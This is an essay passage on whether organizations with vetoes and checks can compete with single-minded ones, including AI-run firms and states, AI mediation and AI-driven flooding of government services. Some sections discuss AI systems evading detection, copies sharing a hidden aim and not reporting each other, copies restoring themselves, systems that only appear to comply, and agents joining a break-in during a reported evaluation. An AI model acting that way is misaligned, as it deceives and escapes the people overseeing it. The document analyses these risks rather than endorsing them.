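Dan Reiter and Allan Stam, whose work Stasavage cites, argue from more than a century of wars that democracies are more likely to win than autocracies. The opposite should be true if checks were a serious handicap in war. Reiter and Stam offer two main explanations. Soldiers from democracies may fight with more initiative, and elected leaders may be more careful about which wars they start, because voters punish them for losing.

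Caution alone can produce a large difference in win rates. Suppose two states with equally good armies each have ten opportunities to start a war, with chances of victory of 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. A leader who attacks whenever the chance of victory is above 50% will fight five wars and win an average of 75% of them. A leader who requires at least an 80% chance will fight two and win an average of 90%.

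A leader with a higher win rate can still win fewer wars. The cautious leader can expect only 1.8 victories, compared with 3.75 for the bolder ruler, but also only 0.2 defeats, compared with 1.25. Caution is therefore a disadvantage where victories add up and defeats do little damage, but an advantage where one defeat can be fatal.

Other political scientists dispute the finding itself. Michael Desch objected that many of the wars were poor tests, because one side was much stronger or because democracies and autocracies fought on the same side. He concluded that the type of government hardly matters. Alexander Downes reanalyzed Reiter and Stam's data, adding the draws they had left out and separating the states that joined a war already under way. Democracies then no longer had a clear advantage. He also argued that domestic politics can push an elected leader into a war he expects to go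 badly, as it did with Lyndon Johnson in Vietnam.

These criticisms cast doubt on whether democracies have an advantage in war, but they do not show that democracies are worse at it. They also provide little evidence about the effect of vetoes, since an elected leader may face few checks on the use of force.

The Dutch Republic is a better test of vetoes because its provinces, and the towns within them, could refuse to pay for ships. According to Stasavage, the central assembly did not approve the money for an adequate navy until January 1654, several months after the English had defeated the Dutch at sea. Stasavage concludes that the republic eventually succumbed to its decentralized institutions. But the Dutch learned from that defeat. In 1667 a stronger fleet sailed into the River Medway and burned English warships at anchor, and the republic survived until French armies overran it in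 1795.

### How one vote could end a Polish parliament

Poland-Lithuania disappeared in the same year, and its history is the strongest case for the claim that vetoes can destroy a state. It was one of the largest countries in Europe, with an elected king and a parliament of nobles, the Sejm, which by custom made decisions unanimously. In 1652 a deputy named Władysław Siciński objected to extending the session, and the Sejm broke up without passing anything. This became the precedent for the liberum veto, the right of any deputy to end a session by objecting. A session's laws passed or failed together, so a deputy who objected to one tax could cancel everything else the session had agreed on.

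Under the liberum veto, a session of 200 deputies would have only about a 13% chance of surviving if each deputy had a 1% chance of objecting. The rule also made Poland very easy to sabotage, because a foreign government needed to win over only one deputy to defeat a bill, rather than the hundred or so it would have needed under majority rule. Only one Sejm passed any laws during the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, which ended in 1763.

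Poland's neighbors exploited the veto by bribing deputies to break up sessions of the Sejm, and Russia and Prussia agreed to preserve the Polish constitution. Without new taxes, the country could not pay for a modern army. In 1717 the Sejm had provided for only 24,000 soldiers. Prussia, which had far fewer people, had about 80,000 by 1740. A treaty of 1768 made Russia the guarantor of Poland's fundamental laws, including the veto. Four years later Russia, Prussia and Austria each took a piece of the country in the first of three partitions.

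Polish nobles could get around the veto by forming a confederation, a temporary league for a stated purpose, which allowed the Sejm to decide by majority vote. A Sejm that met on these terms in 1788 voted to enlarge the army to 100,000, and on May 3, 1791, it adopted a new constitution that abolished the liberum veto. Some nobles who opposed the reform asked Russia for help, and a Russian army invaded in 1792. Russia and Prussia took more territory in 1793, and in 1795 they and Austria divided what was left.

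This history supports several steps of the case against pluralism. A veto paralyzed the government, more decisive rivals exploited the paralysis, and three states under powerful monarchs took the country's place. It also shows that reform can come too late, because rivals who benefit from a country's vetoes have a reason to attack when it tries to abolish those vetoes.

However, the liberum veto was much more extreme than the checks in most pluralistic organizations. The constitution of 1791 kept an elected parliament and replaced unanimity with majority voting, so Poland could have become more decisive without handing power to one person. Even with a terrible decision rule, the country lasted more than 140 years after Siciński's objection and survived a devastating Swedish invasion that began in 1655. It lay between three expanding powers, and the veto might not have proved fatal if Poland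 had been an island.

### Which states survived in Europe

Poland's elimination as a state in 1795 is famous partly because it was unusual. If competition had quickly eliminated weak or indecisive states, Europe should have consisted of a few large, centralized ones long before then. In Spruyt's history, territorial states took about three centuries to displace the Hansa.

Scott Abramson's research on European states between 1100 and 1790 suggests that even this account exaggerates the pressure war put on small states. He found that they continued to thrive well into the period when historians had expected large territorial states to replace them. He attributes much of this to economic growth, because rich towns could afford to stay independent.

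This evidence is about size, though, and a small state can be an autocracy. Princes ruled many of the small German states. Venice and Switzerland are more relevant. The Venetian nobility surrounded its head of state with councils that could overrule him, and the republic lasted for about a thousand years, until Napoleon conquered it in 1797. The Swiss cantons had hardly any central government for centuries. They lost their independence to France in 1798 but recovered it, and Switzerland is still one of the most decentralized countries in the world. These cases show that states with many checks could survive for a very long time among powerful monarchies, but not that the checks made them strong, since Venice's lagoon and Switzerland's mountains also helped protect them.

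Selection among states has probably weakened since then. Very few countries have disappeared through conquest since 1945, so a slow government today is more likely to lose an election or be replaced by a different kind of government than to lose its country.

### Why lenders like a ruler who can be stopped

Checks can also make a state stronger by making its promises believable. A king with unchecked power can refuse to repay his debts, so lenders charge him more or don't lend at all. MacIntyre traces this idea to the economic historian Douglass North, whose 1989 article with Barry Weingast about England is its best-known statement.

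Suppose lenders want an average return of 4% and lose everything if the ruler defaults. If they think there is a 10% chance of default each year, they must charge about 15.6% interest. If a parliament can stop the ruler from defaulting and the chance falls to 1%, they need to charge only about 5%. A government that can afford £1 million a year in interest can then borrow almost £20 million instead of about £6.4 million, which pays for roughly three times as many ships and soldiers.

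England's experience broadly fits this. In 1672 Charles II suspended payments to the bankers who had lent him money. After the revolution of 1688, the crown depended on Parliament for its revenue, and many of the government's lenders sat in Parliament or had allies there. The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, during a long war with France. The government still paid 8% on a large loan from the new Bank of England in 1694, but by the middle of the eighteenth century it could borrow at about 3%. Interest rates took decades to fall that far, and taxes rose steeply in the meantime, so Parliament's veto can't explain the whole improvement.

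The Dutch Republic also borrowed at some of the lowest rates in Europe, although its towns could refuse to pay for warships. The people who governed the towns had lent a lot of the money themselves and were unlikely to vote for a default.

Poland had more vetoes than either country, and they did not make it a good borrower. Lenders need to know that a government will keep its promises and can raise enough tax to repay them. The English Parliament could stop the king from breaking a promise, and it could also pass a tax by majority vote. Every deputy in Poland was a veto player, whereas a new tax in England needed the consent of only three: the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the monarch. MacIntyre counted the same number in the Philippines.

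## Arguments that AI-run organizations would outcompete pluralistic ones

Even the most powerful leaders, such as Suharto in Indonesia and the chairman of the computer company First, have had to rely on people with their own goals. The leader of an AI-run organization might not have to, because its workers would all pursue that one person's goals. No large firm or state runs this way yet, so the claim that such organizations would outcompete pluralistic ones is based on arguments and models.

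### Workers who all serve one principal

Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, begins by asking why companies stop growing. Size has advantages, since large companies spread fixed costs over more sales and a merger can remove a markup. Suppose one company has a monopoly on buckles, which cost $20 each to make, and another has a monopoly on car seats, which cost nothing to make apart from the buckle. At a price of $50, parents buy 50 seats a day, and each extra dollar on the price reduces sales by one. If the companies set their prices separately, the buckle maker charges $60, and the seat maker charges $80 and sells 20 seats. A merged company would charge $60, sell 40 seats and earn a third more than the two separate companies combined.

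Dai argues that companies stop growing because coordination costs rise faster than headcount. Ten workers form 45 pairs who might have to agree on something, while a hundred form 4,950. Dai attributes most of these costs to differences in values. Employees look after their own careers and hide what they know, so managers have to monitor them.

Suppose instead that the workers are copies of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do nearly any work a person can, and that each copy is intent-aligned with the chief executive, meaning that it tries to do what the chief executive wants. Dai argues that this would remove almost all the costs of differing values and let the company grow much larger. Dai sees no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI should not run a whole economy. Some governments might therefore nationalize everything, put it under an AGI that answers to one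 leader or a small group, and outcompete countries that refuse to.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah found this argument quite compelling, provided that people can build human-level systems and align them this way. He expected antitrust law to keep restraining companies, so he worried mainly about governments, especially stable authoritarian regimes. At first he doubted that differing values were the main problem, because at large companies he had shared the company's aims but found its plan too big and complicated to understand easily. After discussing it with Dai, he was more convinced that principal-agent problems are the larger problem.

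Shah also asked what would make less efficient countries disappear. Dai replied that they would not have to disappear, only fall so far behind in resources and bargaining power that their views hardly mattered. This could take decades. If a unified state grows 6% a year and a pluralistic one of the same size grows 3%, the pluralistic state's share of their combined output falls from half to a fifth in about 48 years. Dai also acknowledged that a similar prediction had been wrong. Many Western intellectuals once expected, on theoretical grounds, that Soviet central planning would outperform markets.

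Shared aims do not remove all the work of coordination. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams of AI agents with a common goal took nearly four times as many turns as a single agent.

### Firms made of copies

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes how such a company might work, though he is only 25% sure the description is roughly right. He imagines Google run by an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Copies of this AI replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the code and answer every customer. A central "mega-Sundar" absorbs what the copies learn, and the company spends billions of dollars on computing power for its decisions.

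Most of these gains come from better information and skills, which do not require a single aim:

| What the firm gains | Source of the gain | Could a firm with a divided board have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Many copies of its best engineers | Skill | Yes |
| A central system that learns from every copy | Information | Yes, if the groups agree to pool their data |
| Much more analysis before each decision | Computing power | Yes |
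| Workers who do not put their own careers first | Shared aims | Yes, among the workers |
| One consistent strategy for every product | Shared aims | Only where the board agrees |

A hospital whose doctors, owners and donors disagree about priorities could still copy its best radiologist a thousand times. If most of the advantage of AI firms comes from the factors in the first three rows, pluralistic organizations that adopt AI will get most of that advantage too.

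Patel also answers Yudkowsky's argument that corporations pass on little of their character. He draws on the writer Gwern Branwen's observation that corporations cannot replicate themselves because they are made of people. A firm made of software could copy its staff, knowledge and culture, so selection among firms could accumulate improvements. But exact copying would preserve a pluralistic firm's rules equally well, so it would make selection stronger without determining which kind of firm selection favors.

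Patel does not think one firm will inevitably take over the economy. Internal planning needs outside correction from profits and losses, and a company that grows too large may lose touch with what customers want. He also expects a worse principal-agent problem at the top. The AI managers would know everything about the business while the shareholders would know as little as they do now, so even a company free of office politics could neglect its owners.

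### A model of central ownership

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) model the narrower question of whether headquarters or local managers should own a business's assets. They respond to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planning cannot work well because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people in many different places.

The simplest version of the model has a headquarters and two managers, who might each run a cafe. First, the three agree on who will own the cafes. Then each puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighborhood likes to eat. Finally, they bargain over how to divide the earnings. A manager who owns a cafe could run it without headquarters, which strengthens the manager's bargaining position and gives the manager more reason to put in effort.

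The division follows the Shapley value, which averages what each person adds over every order in which the three could join the business. Two numbers then determine the managers' incentives:

- Lambda (λ) is the gain from joint direction. If λ is 2, a manager's effort is worth twice as much when headquarters controls both cafes as when it controls only one.
- Alpha (α) is what a manager can achieve alone, as a fraction of what the same effort achieves together with headquarters.

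Suppose an extra hour of a manager's effort adds $6 when the manager and headquarters run one cafe together. In one of the six possible orders, the manager joins when only headquarters is there, so this partnership counts for a sixth. In three of the six, headquarters has not joined yet, so what the manager can do alone counts for half. The manager's reward for the hour is therefore:

- if headquarters owns both cafes: 6λ/6 = λ dollars
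- if the manager owns the cafe: 6/6 + 6α/2 = 1 + 3α dollars

Under either arrangement, the manager also gets a third of what the hour adds when all three work together. Headquarters always has more incentive to put in effort when it owns the cafes, so central ownership is better whenever λ is greater than 1 + 3α.

If λ is 2 and α is 0.2, the manager earns $2 for the hour under central ownership and $1.60 as an owner, so central ownership is better. If α is 0.5, the manager would earn $2.50 as an owner and so would work harder. But headquarters would still work harder if it owned the cafes, and the model does not determine which effect is larger.

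The result reverses if the managers' knowledge cannot be transferred. Suppose only the second manager knows the second cafe's customers, and the cafe is worthless without that knowledge. When headquarters works with the first manager alone, owning the second cafe adds nothing, so the gain from joint direction disappears. The first manager's reward under central ownership drops to $1, less than an owner would get, and headquarters works equally hard under central or local ownership. Local ownership is then better however large λ is, as long as managers can achieve something alone.

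AI could undo this reversal by capturing knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads. A shopkeeper might once have known better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's headquarters can now learn this from sales data. Once headquarters can own the knowledge as well as the cafe, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

AI also lets headquarters keep track of more cafes. If headquarters can handle K of a chain's N cafes, central ownership is better when λ is greater than (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). In a chain of 100 cafes with λ at 2 and α at 0.2, headquarters must be able to handle at least 61 for central ownership to be better. But the model covers only chains in which headquarters owns every cafe or none, while a real chain could own 60 and franchise the rest.

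Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe several forces that could keep decisions local. People may remain better at reading faces and at handling rare cases for which little data exists. Signals take time to travel, which matters for drones in combat and rovers on Mars. Even AI agents cannot write contracts that cover every contingency, so local decision-makers may need their own authority. Merger rules, privacy laws and professional licensing also limit centralization, and people may insist on human judges. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the technical limits to shrink as AI improves, but note that local decision-making may have an advantage in turbulent periods, as Aghion and colleagues found among manufacturers in the 2008–2009 recession.

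People who argue that AI-run organizations would outcompete pluralistic ones rely mostly on evidence from older information technology. In the 1980s, software at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies sent each store instructions on when to mix dough and hand out free samples. The market share of the four largest American retailers rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. These examples suggest that technology can centralize decisions, but a few large pluralistic companies can dominate an industry as easily as a few single-minded ones.

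The model treats headquarters as one party with one interest, so it cannot show whether a united headquarters does better than a divided one. It also does not fit Dai's argument well, because ownership matters in the model only if managers pursue their own interests. Workers who shared headquarters' goals would work equally hard whoever owned the cafe, so headquarters could leave decisions to them without weakening their incentives.

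### Selection against human institutions

Kulveit and colleagues extend their argument about competition between companies to states. A country that relies on people for defense, regulation or economic development may fall behind one that gives more power to AI. They also explain how checks on a government could weaken even if no rival outcompetes it. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, and most governments need tax revenue from people who work. A government with AI soldiers and revenue from AI companies would need neither. They compare it to an oil state, which can pay less attention to its citizens because it does not depend on their taxes.

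Another argument is that the economy, the state and culture probably won't keep one another in check. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money to influence laws and public opinion. If a government supports everyone who has lost a job to AI, it solves an economic problem but gains power over people who now depend on it for income.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet the usual conditions for selection, because they vary, developers copy them, and some spread more than others. A system told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will generally do better. Many internal checks are also constraints, so the same argument applies to them.

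But Hendrycks also gives reasons to doubt that an organization of AI agents would act as a single agent. In 2010, the US Department of Agriculture urged Americans to eat more cheese while the Food and Drug Administration urged them to eat less saturated fat. An AI that delegates work to other AIs could create similar conflicts, because dividing a goal into parts can distort it, and the agents responsible for each part may try to preserve themselves. Even agents with the same goal can produce a result that none of them wants. Hendrycks cites Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which neighborhoods become highly segregated although every resident wants some diversity.

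Joe Carlsmith's talk *Can Goodness Compete?* (2025) considers whether good values are a disadvantage in competition. According to the strategy-stealing assumption, they are not, because people with good values can gather resources in the same way as their rivals and differ only in how they use them. The assumption fails if people with good values object to the winning strategy itself. For example, a pluralistic company can buy the same AI workers as its single-minded rival, but it cannot remain pluralistic if it copies the rival's practice of overruling everyone who disagrees.

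Carlsmith's extreme case is a "locust", a competitor that wants only to grow and would burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. If all competitors dislike a wasteful race, they can agree to slow down, but a locust has no reason to.

Carlsmith does not claim to know which political systems compete best, and he warns that a century of success for liberal societies is a small sample of the possible arrangements. He also doubts that competitors can be ranked on a single scale, since a shark would beat a gorilla in water but lose on land. He thinks that the best futures would require limits on competition, but that enforcing them could lead to tyranny or to the stagnation typical of guilds and monopolies. The enforcer would need a great deal of power, which makes this remedy awkward for anyone who wants to protect pluralism.

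### Replies to the selection argument

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse. They describe a society that slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas people usually organize against changes that threaten them. This is a good reason to doubt that current trends will simply continue, but Jedlička does not estimate how strong the opposition would be. The timing of the opposition also matters, because a strike works only while the company still needs the strikers.

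*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes that selection will make AI selfish. Animals evolved to compete for resources, but people select AI systems for being useful, which makes them submissive and prone to flattering people. If this is right, AI may be less likely to seize power for itself, but it could still help a single-minded organization because it would be less likely to object to the founder's decisions.

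Millidge (2025) argues in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* that intense competition often produces diversity. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single kind has replaced the others. When one species becomes common, others gain more by exploiting its weaknesses, an effect called frequency-dependent selection. Competitors can also form coalitions against whoever is ahead. Millidge thinks such cooperation requires roughly equal power, repeated dealings and a memory of who has cheated.

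But the same talk supports Dai. Millidge suggests that ancient empires stopped growing because a pharaoh had to send out generals who might want to be pharaoh themselves. An AI could send a copy of itself instead. He thinks the world may end up irreversibly under a single mind. The main obstacle he sees is "mind cancer", in which copies drift apart and start to reproduce for their own benefit.

This drift could be fast if AI systems design their own successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) points out that a successor may have little in common with its parent after just one generation. Patel's firm keeps its character by copying workers exactly, but a firm that constantly redesigns its workers to stay competitive could lose the shared aims that gave it an advantage.

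Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model one reason selection could favor AI systems that help people. Copies of a system run on the same software and often in the same data centers, so one fault can stop them all. Their survival may then depend on whether people choose to restore them.

Suppose that in an ordinary period each copy that serves only itself leaves three successors, and each copy that helps people leaves two. In one period out of five, a shared failure stops every copy, and people restore only the helpful ones. If no copies help, the line dies out at the first failure. If all copies help, the line grows 16-fold over five periods. It grows fastest, about 20-fold, if 60% of the copies help. Selection therefore favors lines in which many copies help, even though helping is a disadvantage in most periods.

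This works only if people can tell which copies have been helpful. In this example, selection would favor no helping at all if more than about 43% of the selfish copies also came back, either because people restored them by mistake or because the copies could restore themselves. Lo and Zhao also point out that checking how AI systems behave takes effort and benefits everyone, so people may leave it to others. Strong penalties for misbehavior can also favor systems that only appear to comply. Even when some helpful behavior survives, it may not be enough to keep people from dying out.

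### Weak links in a firm of copies

A firm run by copies of one AI model would have trouble checking its own decisions. In the car-seat example where a bad design loses 3, a second independent approval turned an average loss into a profit. If the second evaluator is a copy of the first and sees the same file, it will approve the same designs, and the company will lose money again. The company could use a different model for the second review without giving up its single aim, but it would then have to align another system.

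Dai's argument also depends on the copies serving their principal. If the alignment fails, it may fail in every copy at once. A disloyal manager at an ordinary company usually has colleagues who might report them, but copies that shared a hidden aim would have no reason to report each other. Lo and Zhao mention a 2026 evaluation in which about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face.

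Rare failures could cancel out the advantage of faster growth. Suppose pluralistic firms grow 3% a year and firms of copies grow 5%, but each firm of copies has a 2% annual chance of a failure that destroys it. The two groups' total output would then grow at almost the same rate. But the surviving firms of copies would be very large, so the failures would not protect pluralism in a market where the largest firm takes everything.

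A unified firm would still have to deal with customers, lenders, landowners and regulators. Suppose launching a new car seat takes 6 weeks of internal arguments and 24 weeks of crash tests and official certification. Eliminating the arguments would save only a fifth of the total time. A state that had nationalized everything could skip its own certification, but it might have to pay more to borrow abroad, since nobody at home could stop its leader from defaulting.

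Cheaper coordination could also help separate organizations work together. Patel predicts larger firms based on Ronald Coase's theory that companies exist because doing things internally can be cheaper than buying them on the market. But if AI makes contracts between firms cheaper as well, the theory does not imply that firms will grow. AI might also shorten the kind of standoff that Alesina and Drazen describe, if each side's AI representative could prove how much the delay was harming it. Hendrycks suggests that cooperative AI systems could band together against exploitative ones, but warns that such a league could itself concentrate power.

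Finally, a workforce can share one aim even if its owners do not. Carlsmith distinguishes labor from the values that direct it, as when parents hire a security guard to protect their children. Similarly, investors, a union and safety advocates could share a board and direct a workforce of copies that all try to carry out the board's decisions. A company with 10,000 workers and 10 directors has about 50 million pairs of workers but only 45 pairs of directors. If coordination costs depend on the number of pairs, this company would get nearly all the savings that Dai describes and still be pluralistic.

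Disagreements on that board would hold up more work than they do today, because the workforce could act on a decision within minutes. A rule such as consensus with qualification would therefore be more valuable. The directors would also have to prevent any one of them from taking over the workforce. Executives at First quietly resisted, but AI copies that obeyed whoever held the password would not. A single director who obtained it could therefore turn a pluralistic company into a single-minded one in an afternoon, even without pressure from competitors.

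## Trials of AI as an aid to agreement

AI might help people who share power agree sooner, but how much sooner depends on where the time goes. Suppose the car-seat company wants to build a new factory, and its owners, its union and the local council must all consent. The delay has five parts:

| Part of the delay | Example | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering and reading information | Officials read 3,000 comments from residents | Cut most of it |
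| Drafting | Lawyers write and rewrite the agreement | Cut most of it |
| Scheduling | Everyone waits three weeks for a free afternoon | Replace some meetings with written rounds |
| Bargaining | Each side makes offers and hides what it would accept | Exchange offers faster, but not make people reveal their limits |
| Real conflict of interest | The union will lose jobs at the old factory | Find a trade that compensates the losers, if there is one |

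Most trials so far have tested reading and drafting.

### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) report the best-known experiments in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. In the experiments, 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

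Each person had five minutes to write an opinion in private. One language model then wrote many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system simulated an election from these predicted rankings and showed the group the leading statements. Members ranked them and criticized the winner, and the system used these criticisms to revise it. The whole process took about 15 minutes per question.

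To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues made one member of each of 75 groups a mediator. The mediators were amateurs, but they had some training and earned a bonus for every statement the group liked best. Members preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time.

The discussions also brought people closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side minus the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. People who only read and rated each other's opinions did not move closer. The machine's revised statements gave minorities slightly more weight than their share of the group, so the increase in agreement did not come from ignoring them.

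But groups moved roughly as much when they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the procedure may matter more than the AI. If these groups had needed unanimity to act, about 61% of the questions would still have ended in deadlock.

There is little evidence on whether AI helps people decide sooner. The machine wrote a statement in seconds and the human mediators took several minutes, but the experiment could not test how long groups needed to decide, because they all followed a set procedure. Saving a few minutes of drafting would also do little to shorten most real delays. Even a thousand opinions of the average length, 65 words, would take one person only about four and a half hours to read.

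The participants also had nothing to lose by agreeing. When 200 people chosen to represent the UK population discussed nine national issues, there was some evidence that opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five, but opinion on Brexit did not move. A union that expects to lose 300 jobs would probably respond more as the participants did on Brexit.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case, the reform of the American rules for allocating donated kidneys. Public consultations led to a widely praised system, but the process took 20 years. An AI mediator could have summarized each round of comments overnight, but reading and drafting are very unlikely to have taken most of that time.

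*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that optimizing for consensus may conflict with real deliberation. Consensus can also leave a practical decision unsettled. Everyone at the car-seat company could endorse a statement that safety and speed both matter and still not know whether to launch on Monday.

### Sorting comments and processing permits

Governments have started using AI to read responses to public consultations. The British government's tool, Consult, sorts them by theme. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The government estimates that officials spend 75,000 days a year processing consultation responses,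 at a cost of £20 million.

The government also says that Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the two groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison is biased in Consult's favor, because Consult could match either group. The F1 score is a fairer measure. It combines the share of a reviewer's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that the reviewer finds. Consult scored 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other. By this measure, Consult was still at least as consistent with the experts as they were with each other, but the gap was much smaller.

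If both kinds of error are equally common, a score of 0.8 means that the experts would not have used about one in five of the tool's labels, and that the tool missed about one in five of theirs. This matters little for counting how many people complained about water bills, but it could matter a lot if the only warning about a dangerous pipe ends up under the wrong heading. DSIT (2025), the British technology ministry, reported a score of 0.76 in an earlier, smaller trial on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. By July 2026 Consult had a waiting list, and the government planned to offer it to all departments in 2027, according to the UK government's *Consult* (2026).

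The UK housing ministry's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (MHCLG, 2026) reports that in a Greater Cambridge trial, a tool called PlanAI summarized three consultations in 16 minutes, a job that had taken officials 18.5 hours. Five more planning authorities then tried the tool and saved around 90% of the time, according to MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026). Much of the time saved at this stage can still be lost elsewhere in the planning process.

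But some of these authorities spent two to three weeks removing personal details, formatting the data and rerunning the tool until the results were usable. If summarizing by hand takes 20 working days, a 90% saving reduces this to two, but 15 days of extra preparation would cut the council's total saving to three days. Greenwich also found that PlanAI had matched some comments to the wrong policies. MHCLG gives no error rate. It stresses that officers still have to check the output and that the tool does not weigh one view against another.

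The government is also testing AI on planning applications. *AI tools aimed at modernising planning unveiled* (Eichler, 2026) reports two new tools meant to process applications faster, but it is too early for good figures on how many weeks they save. They could save a lot if the main problem is a shortage of staff. In a survey by the engineering firm AtkinsRéalis, 69% of respondents called limited resources at planning authorities the main cause of delay (Eichler, 2026, *Resource shortages blamed for planning delays*). These are only opinions, but they fit Liscow's view that American agencies build slowly partly because they have too few planners.

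### Cheaper objections

The same technology helps people who want to stop a project. A British service called Objector charges £45 for what it calls "policy-backed objections in minutes", according to eWeek's *How AI Is Fueling a New Wave of Nimbyism*. It scans a planning application and ranks possible grounds for objection by their likely impact. It then writes letters, planning committee speeches and videos to influence councillors, according to a news report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Solve for the NIMBY equilibrium?* (2025).

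The founders say they want to level the playing field, and they have a point, because developers can afford planning lawyers and most neighbors cannot. But an objection that cites invented law creates work for whoever has to check it. The planning lawyer Sebastian Charles warns in The Negotiator's *‘Supercharged’ AI-created nimbyism to jam planning* that councillors could easily believe AI-written speeches full of made-up cases.

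*Is AI Good for Democracy?*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, describes an arms race in which people use AI to write comments, agencies use AI to read them, and neither side keeps an advantage for long. Brazil's courts, for example, began using AI to sort cases and then received more cases filed with AI's help.

Suppose a council receives 200 objections that take six minutes each to read, or 20 hours in total. If AI doubles the number of objections and makes each one ten times as long, reading them by hand takes 400 hours. A tool that saves 90% of that time reduces it to 40 hours, which is still twice the original reading time.

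The tenfold length is plausible. 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in The Guardian, cites an association of local government lawyers who say that most complaints are now ten times as long as before. The longest ran to about 200 pages. The number of requests may be rising more slowly. London's transport authority received a record 4,769 requests for information in 2025–26, only 5% above the previous peak.

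Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 surges in 11 jurisdictions that officials or other reputable sources attribute at least partly to AI. For example, cases at some German social courts rose by 55% in 2025, and some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. They can't show how much of the increase AI caused, and some of the surges began before the release of ChatGPT. They describe the harm so far as moderate.

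The harm is greatest where the law requires officials to deal with every submission individually. A council can answer 500 similar letters about traffic with one paragraph, but a court can't decide 500 lawsuits that way. This matters for Fukuyama's argument because lawsuits, rather than letters, delay many American permits.

Many procedures work only because few people use them. Freedman (2026) argues in *Drowning in slop* that modern states often make procedures difficult on purpose, to ration demand. If AI removes the difficulty, a country can become more of a vetocracy without adding any veto points.

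Governments can quickly restore the difficulty, for example by charging fees, and Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to stop most surges. But fees deter poor people more than rich ones, so the check would remain available mainly to those who can afford it. Simpler forms and digital identity verification would be fairer, but they can take years to introduce. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) also warns against introducing new rationing without thinking it through.

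### Less delay, but a wider gap

Suppose these problems can be solved and AI makes all the paperwork ten times faster. Without AI, an organization that shares power takes twelve months to make a major decision, seven for paperwork and five for bargaining. A rival with a single decision-maker takes three months, all for paperwork.

| | Shared decision | Sole decider | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
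| Before AI | 12 months | 3 months | 9 months | 4 |
| After AI | 5.7 months | 0.3 months | 5.4 months | 19 |

The organization now reaches the shared decision more than six months sooner, and it is 5.4 months behind its rival instead of nine. But the rival, which used to decide four times as fast, now decides nineteen times as fast. Even if the paperwork took no time, the five months of bargaining would remain.

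The difference in months matters when each month of delay does the same amount of harm. If the car-seat company loses $400,000 in sales for every month a rival is ahead, AI cuts its loss from $3.6 million to about $2.2 million. The difference also matters when officials are responding to a disease that spreads at the same speed whether or not they have AI.

The ratio matters more when rivals take turns and each move depends on the last, as in a price war or a cyberattack. In the time the other organization needs for one move, the sole decider could make four before AI and can now make nineteen. But an organization that shares power can sometimes work on several decisions at once, and then the ratio exaggerates its disadvantage.

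The time needed to carry out a decision also narrows the ratio. If each decision leads to six months of building and testing, AI cuts the full cycle from 18 months to 11.7 for the shared decision and from 9 months to 6.3 for the sole decider. The sole decider goes from being twice as fast to slightly less than that. But if AI also makes building and testing ten times faster, the cycles take 6.3 months and 0.9 months, and the sole decider is seven times as fast.

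Faster markets could also cancel out the months saved. If AI shortens a product's life from two years to five months, an organization that takes 5.7 months to decide will be too late to sell it.

Once the paperwork is fast, changing how the bargaining ends saves more time than better software. With consensus with qualification and a one-month limit on discussion, the shared decision would take 1.7 months. The parties could also bargain once about a rule that covers many decisions. Enow, in *The 30-Day problem*, gives the example of the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements for categories of AI systems in advance instead of approving each system separately. If five months of bargaining settled a rule for ten decisions, each decision would take 1.2 months on average. The sole decider would then be four times as fast, the same ratio as before AI.

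### What each side keeps to itself

Bargaining is slow partly because people hide what they would accept. Suppose the company's sales team wants an early launch, which would require the factory workers to agree to overtime. Only the sales team knows how much the early launch is worth, and only the workers know how much they would mind the overtime. The sales team has a reason to understate the value and the workers have a reason to exaggerate the burden, so they may fail to agree even when some payment would leave both better off.

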